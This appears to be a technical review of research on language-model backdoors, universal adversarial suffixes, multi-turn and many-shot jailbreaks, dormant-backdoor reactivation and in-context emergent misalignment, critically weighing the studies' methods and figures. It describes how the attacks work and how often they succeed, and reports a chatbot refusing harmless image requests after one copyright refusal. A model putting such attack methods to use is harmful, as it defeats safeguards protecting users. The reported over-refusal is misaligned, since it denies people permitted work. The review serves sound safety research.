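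Developers can also remove a backdoor whose trigger they don't know by planting a second, known backdoor and then unlearning the known one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports 115 experiments with this method. Planting the new backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones, and unlearning it removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors at once, fine-tuning erased only about 36%. Removing one known backdoor from such a group still eliminated 52 of the 60 others, so the method often, but not always, worked on backdoors with unidentified triggers.

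If the trigger is known, developers can look for the backdoor in the activations. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, averaged a model's activations over replies with and without the trigger and took the difference as a backdoor direction b. Simply deleting this direction from the weights made one model more likely to answer harmful requests, even though its backdoor concerned the sentiment of its replies. The direction overlapped with several directions involved in refusal. Kim and colleagues therefore collected four refusal directions in a matrix R and changed each relevant weight matrix W as follows:

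$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\|u\|^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b$$

The vector u is the part of b that does not overlap with the refusal directions. After the edit, the matrix's output has no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged. This method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences compared, and it reduced the rate to 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code.

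### Triggers defined in a prompt

A prompt can also define a trigger. Suppose the instructions tell a model to answer in French whenever a message contains the word "harbour". The model then answers in English unless the word appears. Deleting the instruction removes the word's effect, because the weights contain no such rule.

In *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024), Zhang and colleagues hid a rule in a customised assistant's instructions that made it give an attacker's chosen label to any text containing a trigger. They did not retrain or edit the underlying models. *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a backdoor that uses worked examples in the prompt instead of an explicit rule. The examples pair a trigger with a particular answer, and the model continues the pattern. Kandpal and colleagues also studied prompts with worked examples,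 but their backdoor was in the weights, which is why fine-tuning could remove it.

Backdoors defined in a prompt respond to a specific trigger and are meant to leave the model's behaviour normal without it, but they store nothing in the weights. A trigger set up during a chat therefore fails in a new conversation. In a customised assistant it keeps working because the product loads the same instructions each time, and a user who cannot see them may reasonably conclude that the model itself has a backdoor. Testing the underlying model on the same input without the instructions would show whether the trigger depends on them. An instruction hidden in a saved note can mislead a tester in the same way.

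A jailbreak can also include such a rule, for instance by telling the model to drop its refusals whenever a certain word appears. Researchers then have to compare requests with and without the word within the jailbroken conversation, because the jailbreak may have made the model more compliant in general.

### Universal suffixes

A universal suffix behaves like a planted trigger even though nobody trained the model to respond to it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) describes an automatic search for such strings. The search starts with an arbitrary string, uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a compliant answer more likely, and keeps the replacements that help. When run on many harmful requests at once, it can find a string that also works on new ones.

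The model refuses without the universal suffix and often complies with it, including in fresh conversations. Arditi and colleagues' comparison suggests that random strings may not have this effect. The weakness is in the weights, but it is a by-product of ordinary training. The four features alone therefore cannot always distinguish a universal suffix from a planted backdoor, because the two differ in how the model came to respond to the string.

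The best way to check whether a string's effect comes from suspected training data is to test the string on a model trained the same way without that data. If the string has no effect on that model, as in Rando and Tramèr's control, the effect probably comes from the suspected data. If the string works there too, the data cannot be the cause. Outsiders rarely have such a model, but they can search the training data for the string. A planted trigger should appear there beside unusual replies, unless somebody created the backdoor by editing the weights directly.

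Transfer to other models is weaker evidence. Zou and colleagues found that suffixes developed on open models also worked on commercial ones, which suggests a shared weakness. An arbitrary secret word should not work on another model, though it might if both developers used the same poisoned data or one model descended from the other. Interference with refusal doesn't show whether a trigger was planted or found by search, since Arditi and colleagues found it with a searched string and Kim and colleagues found a related overlap in a model with a planted backdoor.

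### Recovering an unknown trigger

Researchers can use the same kind of search to look for planted triggers, but it often fails. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ContextBench* on models whose triggers they knew. Three versions of Gemma 2 2B answered science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a phrase of one, two or three tokens, the reverse of the password-locked models. The researchers ran two search methods that optimised for wrong answers and checked whether the resulting text contained the phrase.

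The better method recovered the one-token trigger in 5.1% of cases, and the other method did so in 2.5%. Neither recovered either of the two longer phrases. Both methods change one token at a time, and with a longer trigger they may see no sign of progress until every token is correct.

Broad triggers were also hard to find. One model underperformed when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it, and the search never produced text matching this description. Another model responded to news headlines from after mid-2023. The search found some relevant subjects, including the war in Ukraine, but the results scored only 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to those headlines.

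A prompt can produce the behaviour without containing the trigger. In models with a secret password that turned off refusals, the search sometimes found prompts that made the models comply without the password, for example by changing the question or the task. An investigator who did not know the password could mistake one of these prompts for the trigger.

The search worked much better when Graham and colleagues used labelled examples of text with and without the audit trigger. They trained a probe on these examples, then searched for text that activated the internal direction it identified. The resulting prompts caused underperformance in nearly 100% of cases. An investigator with an unfamiliar model would not have such examples, so this result does not show that the method can find an unknown trigger. The models were also small and from 2024 or earlier. Kim and colleagues cite newer work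 that recovers triggers from finished models.

### Dormant backdoors in image models

A defence can stop a backdoor's original trigger from working without fully removing the backdoor. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, examined this in image classifiers and in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but not in chat models. A typical backdoor in an image classifier makes the classifier assign any picture with a certain pattern to a category the attacker chose.

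They first measured how much a defended model still resembled the backdoored one. For each of N layers, they selected the neurons most responsive to the trigger and compared their activity on triggered images between pairs of models. If S is this similarity, A the backdoored model, D the defended model and C a clean model, the backdoor existence coefficient is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A} - S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

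A clean model scores 0 and the backdoored model scores 1. Many defended models scored high even though the original trigger hardly worked on them anymore.

Zhu, Liang and Wu then searched for small changes to the trigger that would make it work again. They kept the defended model's weights fixed, so this is closer to a jailbreak than the relearning experiments are. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the original triggers succeeded 98.3% of the time on average before any defence and 17.0% afterwards. Altered triggers succeeded 93.9% of the time when the researchers had full access to the defended model, and 59.9% when they could only send it images and read its scores, with up to 10,000 queries per image.

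Results from the same search on clean models make these numbers weaker evidence of dormant backdoors than they first appear. The table gives success rates in per cent for four combinations of network and image set.

| Network and images | Clean, full access | Defended, full access | Clean, queries only | Defended, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
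| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |
| Average | 61.7 | 79.3 | 41.4 | 53.4 |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the attack's success did not depend on an old backdoor. The search could find a new trigger in a model that had never had a backdoor, just as a search can find a universal suffix for a language model. The 31-point gap on Tiny ImageNet is better evidence that some of the backdoor remained, though poisoning followed by a defence might have made the network easier to attack in general. Putting a clean network through the same defence before attacking it would help separate that effect.

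Later studies of image and vision-language models found that many defences fail under re-poisoning or other reactivation attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that most of the defences it tested on a vision transformer gave only superficial safety. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), the attack success rate on models defended by pruning returned to a high level after training on as few as 50 poisoned examples. The comparison included other defended models and an undefended one, but no model that had never had the backdoor, so it is unclear whether the pruned models recovered the old backdoor or learned it anew.

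### Reactivation in language models

Fu and Gao (2026) made the missing comparison in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They tested language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters whose backdoors were in adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a frozen model and often share online. Removing the direction most strongly associated with the trigger reduced the attack success rate from 60.4% to 0%. They then trained the defended models on five poisoned examples.

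After one pass through the examples, the success rate returned to 91.7–100% under most of the defences, including the method of Kim and colleagues, while a clean model was still at 0%. The defended models also learned the examples more easily, with a first-pass loss as low as 0.399, compared with 2.270 for a new adapter. This is good evidence that the defences had left part of the backdoor in place. After two passes, however, the clean model had also reached 100%, so measuring only then would have shown no difference. Some of the rates are based on only 12 test prompts.

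Fu and Gao also designed a defence that removed more of the backdoor and added directions from a harmless adapter. In a test with 50 prompts and three runs, it kept the success rate near zero after one pass and at 43.3% after two. Since a clean model reaches 100% after two passes, removal alone cannot explain this resistance. A harmless adapter that had never had the backdoor reached 41.7%, which suggests the protection came from the harmless training.

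The experiments change the weights, so they differ from Zhu, Liang and Wu's attack with an altered trigger. Someone who can train the model on five poisoned examples can plant the backdoor in a clean model almost as quickly as restore it. What remains of the backdoor matters more if harmless training can bring the behaviour back, because the attacker would not need to act again.

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) reports that fine-tuning often partly restored a backdoor that had been unlearned. The researchers used this observation to design backdoors that would return when someone trained the model on clean data. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes a related attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which a harmful behaviour stays hidden in the model the attacker releases until a user fine-tunes the model for a harmless purpose.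 Because fine-tuning is the trigger, a tester who tries suspicious phrases on the released model could miss the behaviour.

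## Later requests in a jailbroken conversation

After a jailbreak succeeds, its text and the harmful reply stay in the context and can influence every later answer in the conversation. In the largest experiment on this, models answered further harmful requests far more often after a successful attack than after a failed one. The researchers did not report a comparison with fresh conversations, so the size of that difference is still unclear.

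### The many-turn benchmark

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, studied what happens when a user keeps making requests after jailbreaking a model. They used 320 harmful requests from *HarmBench* (2024), a standard test set, to attack 14 open models and one commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The models are from 2023 and early 2024, and they wrote a first draft of the paper in June 2024.

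The researchers used four automated attacks. GCG is the suffix search that Zou and colleagues introduced. PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request until the target complies, and AutoDAN improves handwritten jailbreak prompts through repeated variation and selection. For Claude and the largest open models, they mostly reused attacks developed on a smaller model.

After the model's first reply, Yang and colleagues asked a follow-up question with no further attack. For the unrelated follow-ups, they paired each of the 320 first requests with ten other harmful requests, 3,200 in all, and asked these whether or not the first attack had worked. The related follow-ups covered things such as further detail and likely obstacles. They sorted the first requests into six styles, such as code or step-by-step instructions, and wrote eleven general questions for each style. They asked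 these only when the first attack had succeeded, since there is nothing to expand on after a refusal.

The researchers judged answers to unrelated follow-ups with HarmBench's own classifier, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model that agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time. Related follow-ups make sense only in context, so the researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet read the whole exchange and score the second answer for harm from 1 to 5. They counted a score of 3 or more as a success. On 100 examples, the model's judgments agreed fairly well with the researchers' own (a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

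Averaged over the 15 models, related follow-ups succeeded 53–65% of the time, depending on the first attack, and unrelated ones 20–29%. Rates varied widely between models. After a GCG attack, Llama 2 7B answered 3.75% of the unrelated requests and Zephyr answered 66.4%. The paper's table is a better guide to the related rate than its text, which gives "around 30% to 40%" for all models and attacks. In the table, the rate ranges from 10% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 93% for Mistral 7B.

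### After a successful attack and after a failed one

The related rate covers only conversations in which the first attack worked, while the unrelated rate covers all of them. Since the first attack failed more than half the time on average, comparing the two rates directly exaggerates how much staying on the subject helps.

Yang and colleagues also report how often an unrelated follow-up succeeded after a failed first attack, which allows a fairer comparison. They don't state the denominator, but it can be inferred from their figures. AutoDAN jailbroke Claude 3 Sonnet on only one of the 320 first requests, so 3,190 of the 3,200 follow-ups came after failures. The success rate was 2.56% across all follow-ups (82 of 3,200) and 2.57% after failures (82 of 3,190). The second rate therefore covers only follow-ups to failed attacks, and the figures for the other models also fit this reading.

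If a is the share of first attacks that worked, u the overall success rate of unrelated follow-ups and f their success rate after failures, then their success rate after successful attacks is

$$s = \frac{u - (1-a)f}{a}$$

For Llama 2 7B under GCG, a is 25.94%, u is 3.75% and f is 1.56%, so s is about 10%. The table gives average percentages over the 15 models. The "after success" column for unrelated follow-ups comes from this calculation, and the rest are Yang and colleagues' figures.

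| First attack | First requests answered | Unrelated, all | Unrelated, after failure | Unrelated, after success | Related, after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 46.1 | 21.1 | 9.1 | 37.2 | 55.1 |
| PAIR | 37.7 | 20.4 | 10.7 | 36.1 | 56.1 |
| TAP | 43.4 | 21.2 | 9.9 | 34.5 | 52.9 |
| AutoDAN | 43.9 | 28.7 | 9.7 | 48.3 | 64.7 |

Counting only jailbroken conversations roughly halves the advantage of related questions, from 32–36 percentage points to 16–20. Some of the remaining advantage may come from the judging. A quarter of the first requests ask for copyrighted text, and Claude, the judge, was told to count any answer to a follow-up on those as a violation, even though one follow-up is a harmless question about how to avoid infringing copyright. Claude also saw the harmful first exchange, which may have influenced its judgments despite instructions to ignore it.

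The more interesting gap is between the two columns for unrelated follow-ups. A model was three to five times as likely to answer a new harmful request after a successful attack as after a failed one, and the difference had the same sign in 59 of the 60 combinations of model and attack. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet under AutoDAN, with its single jailbroken conversation. (Several other figures for the best-defended models also come from few conversations. GCG jailbroke Claude on 18 first requests, after which it answered about 74% of the follow-ups, against 7.5% after failures.)

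This is decent evidence that the success of the first attack predicts whether the model complies with later requests, but it doesn't show how much of that compliance the success caused. Conversations with failed attacks also contain an attack prompt, so the presence of strange text alone cannot explain the gap. However, they usually contain a refusal too, which may make the model more cautious. Part of the gap could therefore come from failed attacks lowering compliance rather than successful ones raising it. The prompts that worked may also have been stronger, and could have kept disrupting refusal regardless of how the model first replied.

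### Repeated tries and selected conversations

Yang and colleagues call the extra requests answered in the second turn a "free lunch". They define the gain as the share of the 320 requests for which the direct attack failed but which the model answered at least once as an unrelated follow-up. The gain averages 9–12%.

Each request appears as a follow-up about ten times, though, so a model gets about ten chances to answer it. If a model answered each of these requests 1% of the time, ten independent tries would produce a gain of about 9.6%. A tiny success rate per try could therefore produce the observed gain, and a small model may well reach that rate in a fresh conversation. With 200 follow-ups per first request instead of ten, the gain nearly doubled in the two models tested. The researchers conclude that their earlier figures were a lower bound, which is right for a patient attacker but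 is little evidence about carry-over. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks over several turns, similarly notes that a higher success rate may just reflect a larger search budget.

In the study's longer conversations, Llama 2 7B answered 3.75% of requests at turn two, 78.3% at turn three, 80.2% at turn four and 67.1% at turn five. The 13-billion-parameter version went from 3.2% to 80.3%. Read as a single series, these figures would mean that the models' defences largely failed after the second answer.

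The denominator almost certainly changes between turns two and three. The 3.75% rate covers all 3,200 follow-ups, while the accompanying text describes the later figures as what happens "once the model responds to second-turn questions". That leaves about 120 conversations for Llama 2 7B at turn three. If each later rate also counts only conversations in which the model answered the previous turn, the model was still giving harmful answers in about 2.9% of the original conversations at turn three and 1.6% at turn five.

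Selection alone could produce such a jump. Suppose that in four conversations out of 100 the first attack leaves a model willing to answer anything, while in the other 96 it refuses everything. The success rate is 4% at turn two. Among conversations that succeeded at turn two, it is 100% at turn three, although nothing about any conversation has changed. The real figures do suggest that compliance lasts in the few conversations where it takes hold. They don't show that each harmful answer makes the next more likely. (The table's caption adds to the confusion, because it names the set of related questions but describes the follow-ups as irrelevant.)

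*Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) also reports follow-up success rates above 75% for every model tested, again counting only conversations that the first attack had jailbroken.

### The missing fresh conversation

Yang and colleagues do not report how often the same requests succeed in a fresh conversation without an attack. This baseline would have been easy to add for the unrelated follow-ups, because they come word for word from HarmBench, which defines a "direct request" baseline for this purpose. It is harder to measure for related follow-ups, because a question about "the second step" means nothing on its own. Researchers could rewrite each one as a complete request, or place it after the same harmful text without the jailbreak that produced it.

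The baseline probably differs greatly between models. According to HarmBench, the developers of Mistral 7B used no specific safety measures in training, and Zephyr's developers did not train it to avoid harmful outputs, although Mistral does refuse the most egregious direct requests. These two models have some of the highest follow-up rates in the study. Carry-over may account for much less of Zephyr's 66% than it seems to, while a rise to 10% in Llama 2 7B could be mostly carry-over if that model refuses nearly every direct request.

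A recent experiment without jailbreaks gives some idea of how a previous turn affects compliance with the next request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 60 modest requests, each paired with a larger request that models often refuse. The models received each modest request either as the first message of a conversation or after another turn. All nine models complied less often after answering a harmless question than when the modest request came first. After refusing an unrelated request, seven models complied less often, while two large versions of Claude Opus complied more often.

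If this pattern holds for older models and more harmful requests, the 9–11% success rate after failed attacks is lower than it would be in a fresh conversation, and the 25–39 point gap between the rates after successful and failed attacks overstates the carry-over. An ordinary harmless turn would also be the wrong baseline, because it reduced compliance too. A good experiment would make the same request in a fresh conversation, after a harmless turn, after a failed attack and after a successful one, with the same number of tries in each case.

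Many newer studies of long conversations don't show how models respond to requests after a jailbreak, because they stop too early. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used a fine-tuned model to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 for up to ten rounds. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three in the first round. Each conversation ended as soon as the judges agreed that a jailbreak had succeeded, so the data contain no later requests.

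In conversations without a jailbreak, scores settled towards refusal by rounds six to ten. Refusals could be reinforcing each other. The trend could also come from the attacking model, because Owiredu-Ashley found while developing the system that such models tend to drift from their assigned aim in long conversations.

The attacker's behaviour can also distort measurements taken after a successful jailbreak. *ADVERSA* avoided this problem by ending each conversation at that point, but the conversations in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (2025) continued. Their harm scores tended to fall after a jailbreak because the attacking models had achieved their goal, not because the targets had recovered. DeepSeek-R1 typically stopped seeking harmful information and began to summarise the target's replies, so the target received fewer harmful requests. To measure recovery,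 researchers have to keep the requests equally harmful throughout.

### Earlier turns and the model's activations

Refusal training is weak beyond the first few tokens of an answer, but this doesn't fully explain why a jailbreak carries over to later requests, because each follow-up starts a new answer that the model could refuse. If the model complies more readily the second time, something in the earlier turns must be weakening refusal at the start of the new answer.

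In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft looked for such an effect in Llama 3 8B and a version of it hardened with circuit breaking. They studied Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and moves towards the harmful one in small steps. In automated tests, Crescendo succeeded 64.2% of the time on the original model and 54.2% on the hardened one, although circuit breaking had cut the success rate of various single-prompt attacks to an average of 3.8%.

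The researchers took five successful conversations and varied how many of the earlier turns they gave the model, while keeping the final harmful answer fixed. The shortest version contained only the last prompt and the answer, and the longest contained the whole conversation. The researchers recorded the model's activations at the tokens of the final answer and passed them to a probe. They had trained the probe to distinguish harmful from harmless single exchanges, which it did with more than 99% accuracy.

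As the researchers added earlier turns, the probe classified fewer tokens of the same answer as harmful. In most conversations, adding just one earlier turn produced the sharpest drop. When the researchers replaced the history with a blunt request for the harmful content, the share of tokens classified as harmful rose again. So the model represented identical words as more or less harmful depending on what came before them.

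Two further tests examined which part of the conversation history was responsible. Putting the whole conversation into a single user message gave nearly identical results, so it mattered little whether the text appeared under the assistant's name. Preventing the model from attending to its own earlier replies made the final answer look more harmful in some conversations and changed little in others, where the user's questions presumably had more influence.

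The study suggests one way a jailbroken conversation could affect later answers, but it measured how the model represents an existing answer, not how likely the model was to write it. The sample of five conversations is also very small. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a probe trained on single exchanges may be detecting some other difference between single exchanges and long conversations.

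Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, measured refusal more directly by tracking activity along Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction in Llama 3 8B during a multi-turn role-play attack. At the final layer, this activity was 2.35 for a plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third.

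The drift away from refusal is steady, as Li and colleagues describe it, but about 94% of it came in the first turn, when the attack introduced the role and a milder wording of the request. These figures therefore mix the effects of accumulated history and a well-disguised opening. They are more consistent with a conversation in which the model starts complying early and continues than with one that succeeds by gradually weakening its refusals. The *ADVERSA* jailbreaks also came early, though four cases are too few to add much evidence.

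Both studies used versions of one small model from 2024, and neither followed the jailbreak with unrelated harmful requests. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that the same mechanism explains the follow-ups in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Separate experiments address whether a jailbroken context also changes answers to harmless questions.

### A refusal that spreads to harmless requests

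Refusals can also carry over to later requests. In *The Violation State*, DeVilling (2026) found that ChatGPT kept refusing harmless image requests after it had refused one that would violate copyright. He ran 40 conversations by hand in the web interface on a single day in November 2025, when the product identified its model as GPT-5.1.

In 30 conversations, the experimenter uploaded a watermarked photograph from a property listing and asked ChatGPT to remove the text. ChatGPT refused. He then asked it to generate a new version of the room, and it refused again. He next made four harmless image requests, for a kitchen, a bedroom, an abstract pattern and a coffee cup, and then asked for a short computer program. The ten control conversations began with the four harmless image requests.

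ChatGPT refused 116 of the 120 image requests after the copyright refusals and none of the 40 in the controls. It wrote the program every time. Requests within a conversation are not independent, but the result is equally clear when counted by conversation. ChatGPT refused at least one harmless image in all 30 affected conversations and in none of the ten controls. Starting a new chat cleared the effect, and DeVilling saw no sign that the system treated his account more strictly after 30 violations.

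The control conversations had neither a refusal nor an uploaded image, so the watermarked photograph alone might have caused the effect. Testing the same photograph with a permitted question, or a refused request without a photograph, would settle this. The abstract attributes the effect to a single refusal, but every affected conversation contained two.

DeVilling suggests that the product may set a hidden flag for the conversation after a violation, or may pass the whole history to a safety filter that mistakes the new request for part of the old one. The four exceptions fit the second explanation a little better, since a simple flag should block everything. In 13 conversations ChatGPT attributed the block to the earlier requests, but this is weak evidence because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to the filter's workings.

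DeVilling also reports that the effect did not weaken over about ten minutes, but the timing data are less reliable than the main result. He did not systematically record times in the first 20 conversations, yet the timing analysis covers all 120 requests, and its three time bins add up to 117 refusals instead of 116. One person ran the study on one product, so it shows that a refusal can spread this far but does not show how common the problem is.

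### Clearing the conversation

If the effect of a jailbreak depends on text in the context, removing that text should end it. It is less clear whether further messages can end the effect while the text remains. Shnaidman (2026) tested both approaches in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, using false claims instead of jailbreaks.

He gave seven small open models 500 multiple-choice questions from each of two factual tests, which makes 14 combinations of model and test. In each conversation a user insisted more and more strongly on a particular wrong answer. Shnaidman then applied one of several remedies and measured how much of the pressure remained:

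$$\Delta_i^{\rho} = p_i^{\rho}(w_i) - p_i^{\text{clean}}(w_i)$$

Here $p_i^{\rho}(w_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong answer $w_i$ to question i after remedy ρ, and $p_i^{\text{clean}}(w_i)$ is the same probability in a conversation without pressure. The many-turn benchmark lacks this comparison with a fresh conversation.

Telling the model to ignore the earlier pressure often reduced its effect, but much of the effect remained. On the harder test, the probability Mistral 7B assigned to the wrong answer was still 66 percentage points higher than in a clean conversation. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 27 points higher. A combination counted as restored only if it came very close to its clean results on five measures, including accuracy within one percentage point. By this strict standard, a retraction by the user, a system-level instruction and a request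 to check the answer each restored only two or three of the 14 combinations.

Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary restored 11 of the 14, and rebuilding the question from its facts restored 12. Deleting the pressured turns restored all 14, which is nearly inevitable because the model then reads almost the same text as in the clean condition. Partial deletion was more informative. In the five combinations where Shnaidman tested it, answers improved as he removed more of the pressure but returned to normal only when all of it was gone.

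The models' average accuracy rose from 36.8% to 92.9% when Shnaidman left the pressure in place and added trusted evidence. This is a best case because he derived the evidence from the test itself, but it shows that earlier text in the context need not determine the answer if newer text convincingly contradicts it.

Retraction may work differently for jailbreaks. When a user retracts a false claim, the model must choose between two statements about a fact, whereas a jailbreak acts on refusal, which models are specifically trained to do. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks comes from Li and colleagues, who edited the earlier turns of successful attacks and kept the last request unchanged. The model complied less when they shortened the history or reordered its turns. Inserting a refusal also reduced compliance, especially late in the conversation or in place of the first turn.

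An inserted refusal is the closest thing here to a verbal correction, and it had some effect. But Li and colleagues inserted the refusal into the conversation themselves, which is easier than getting a jailbroken model to produce one. They also did not test an instruction to disregard the earlier turns. Shnaidman's figure of two or three out of 14 does not provide an estimate for jailbreaks.

Li and colleagues' attack still succeeded roughly 70% of the time on Llama 3 8B after all conversation history was removed, a relative drop of 25.5% from 94%. Each new message still contained the role and the disguised request, and the attack still had several turns in which to succeed. Clearing a conversation removes only the effect of earlier turns, so a prompt that can jailbreak the model by itself will do so again.

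Removing only some of the earlier turns is even less dependable. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) found that an attack's progress often depends on only part of the earlier conversation, so a product that drops some old turns to save space may keep the ones the attack depends on. A new chat removes all the old turns, unless the product has stored something from them in its saved memory.

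## Harmful examples in the context and unrelated questions

Harmful text in the context can make some models give bad answers to harmless questions, mostly when something in the context prompts the model to continue in the same way. The effect relies on in-context learning. A model that reads a list of English words, each followed by its French translation, will usually translate the next word too, without being told to.

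### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, used this tendency to get past refusal training. Their prompts contained an invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another, followed by the request they wanted the model to answer. The attack needs a long context. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), models could read only about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, but by April 2024 some could read a million or more.

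With five examples, the attack never worked on Claude 2.0. With 256, it worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models in one test, including GPT-4, give malign answers to yes/no questions about personality. The results fitted a power law, in which n is the number of examples:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ examples})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

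The left side falls as the harmful answer becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, α determines how quickly further examples take effect, and K is the level the curve approaches as the number of examples grows. Performance on harmless tasks improved with more examples in much the same way, which suggests that the attack uses the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to need fewer examples.

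Safety training raised C but did not reduce α, even when the training data included many-shot attacks. If K is zero, the number of examples needed to reach a given probability is proportional to $C^{1/\alpha}$, so doubling C would quadruple that number when α is 0.5. The training therefore made the attack require more examples but did not prevent it. A warning placed before and after the prompt worked much better, cutting the success rate of one 205-example attack from 61% to 2%.

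The examples could work without matching the subject of the final request. When the request involved deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as examples of deception. A varied set of examples apparently teaches the model to comply in general, while a narrow set teaches it to comply only on one subject.

Later work suggests that training can do more than the 2024 results implied. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate reply. This made the curve much flatter, and completely flat on some test sets. The longest attacks that fitted in the context, which had 48 examples on most test sets, almost never succeeded. Some of the difference may be because the training attacks contained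 up to 65 examples, whereas Anil and colleagues had trained on attacks with at most ten. On one test set the curve still sloped, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, or four times as much text as they allowed the model. *PANDAS* (2025) also found that more examples do not always make the attack more successful on newer open models, possibly because developers had trained them against it.

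### Bad advice and unrelated questions

Many-shot jailbreaking gets a model to answer harmful requests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) explains that emergent misalignment is a separate problem because it affects answers to questions that the model has no reason to refuse. Researchers first found it in fine-tuned models, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that cues in the context can bring it out in those that otherwise seem normal.

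In *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (2026), Afonin and colleagues showed that examples in the prompt can produce the same kind of misbehaviour without any fine-tuning. They explain it as a conflict between safety and following the context. In support, they found that telling a model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that "context" covers several different things. The earlier prompts contained a series of questions and harmful answers, and stopped where the next answer should begin. Such a prompt both exposes the model to harmful text and cues it to write more. Liu and colleagues designed their experiments to separate these two influences.

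The experiment used bad advice about investments and extreme sports from public datasets, with ten separate sets of eight answers for each subject. Each set was presented in two versions. One showed the answers after the users' original questions, as examples of how an assistant responds. The other showed the same answers word for word, without the questions, as excerpts from documents to consult. Either version was followed by one of 64 test questions, most of them unrelated to the advice. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro.

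Claude Opus 4.8 judged each answer y on two scales from 0 to 100, one for alignment, a(y), and one for coherence, h(y). An answer counted as broadly misaligned if

$$h(y) \ge 50 \quad\text{and}\quad a(y) < 30$$

Incoherent answers stayed in the total but did not count as misaligned. If EM is the share of misaligned answers, the effect of the presentation is

$$\Delta = \mathrm{EM}_{\text{examples}} - \mathrm{EM}_{\text{documents}}$$

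For finance, the rate was 30.6% with examples and 0.6% with documents, a difference of 30.0 percentage points (95% interval 19.8 to 41.1). For sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%, a difference of 31.6 points before rounding (22.0 to 41.6). The rate was higher with examples for all ten sets in both subjects. In a related run with no examples or documents, Gemini gave no misaligned answers in 256 attempts.

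Some of the test questions involved money or physical risk, so the model could have been repeating advice on a related subject. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 35 questions unrelated to money, physical danger, medicine, crime or vulnerable people. The differences were nearly as large, at 27.4 points for finance and 30.0 for sports. In a separate test with new questions, the model advised someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the examples, it suggested cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

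Human annotators also labelled 320 of the answers without knowing which condition each came from. Two people labelled every answer, and a third decided the six on which they disagreed. They found misalignment in 31.3% of the finance answers and 26.3% of the sports answers after examples, compared with 0% and 1.3% after documents. The large difference is therefore not an artifact of the automatic judge.

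### Which part of the prompt matters

The examples differed from the documents in several ways, including the question-and-answer layout and the heading. Liu and colleagues changed these features separately, using one set of finance answers and 128 responses for each version.

| Presentation of the same eight answers | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Questions and answers, with the next answer left open | 37.5 |
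| Documents to consult | 0.0 |
| Documents without a heading | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0 |
| Questions and answers labelled as other people's cases | 0.8 |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9 |
| The same log with a request to continue its style | 52.3 |
| Documents with a request to continue their style | 68.0 |

Neither the layout nor the heading explains the difference. Questions and answers had almost no effect when they were labeled as negative examples or somebody else's cases. A plain log of an assistant's answers produced 5 misaligned responses out of 128, and adding a request to continue in the same style raised that to 67. With the same request, even the documents led to harmful responses.

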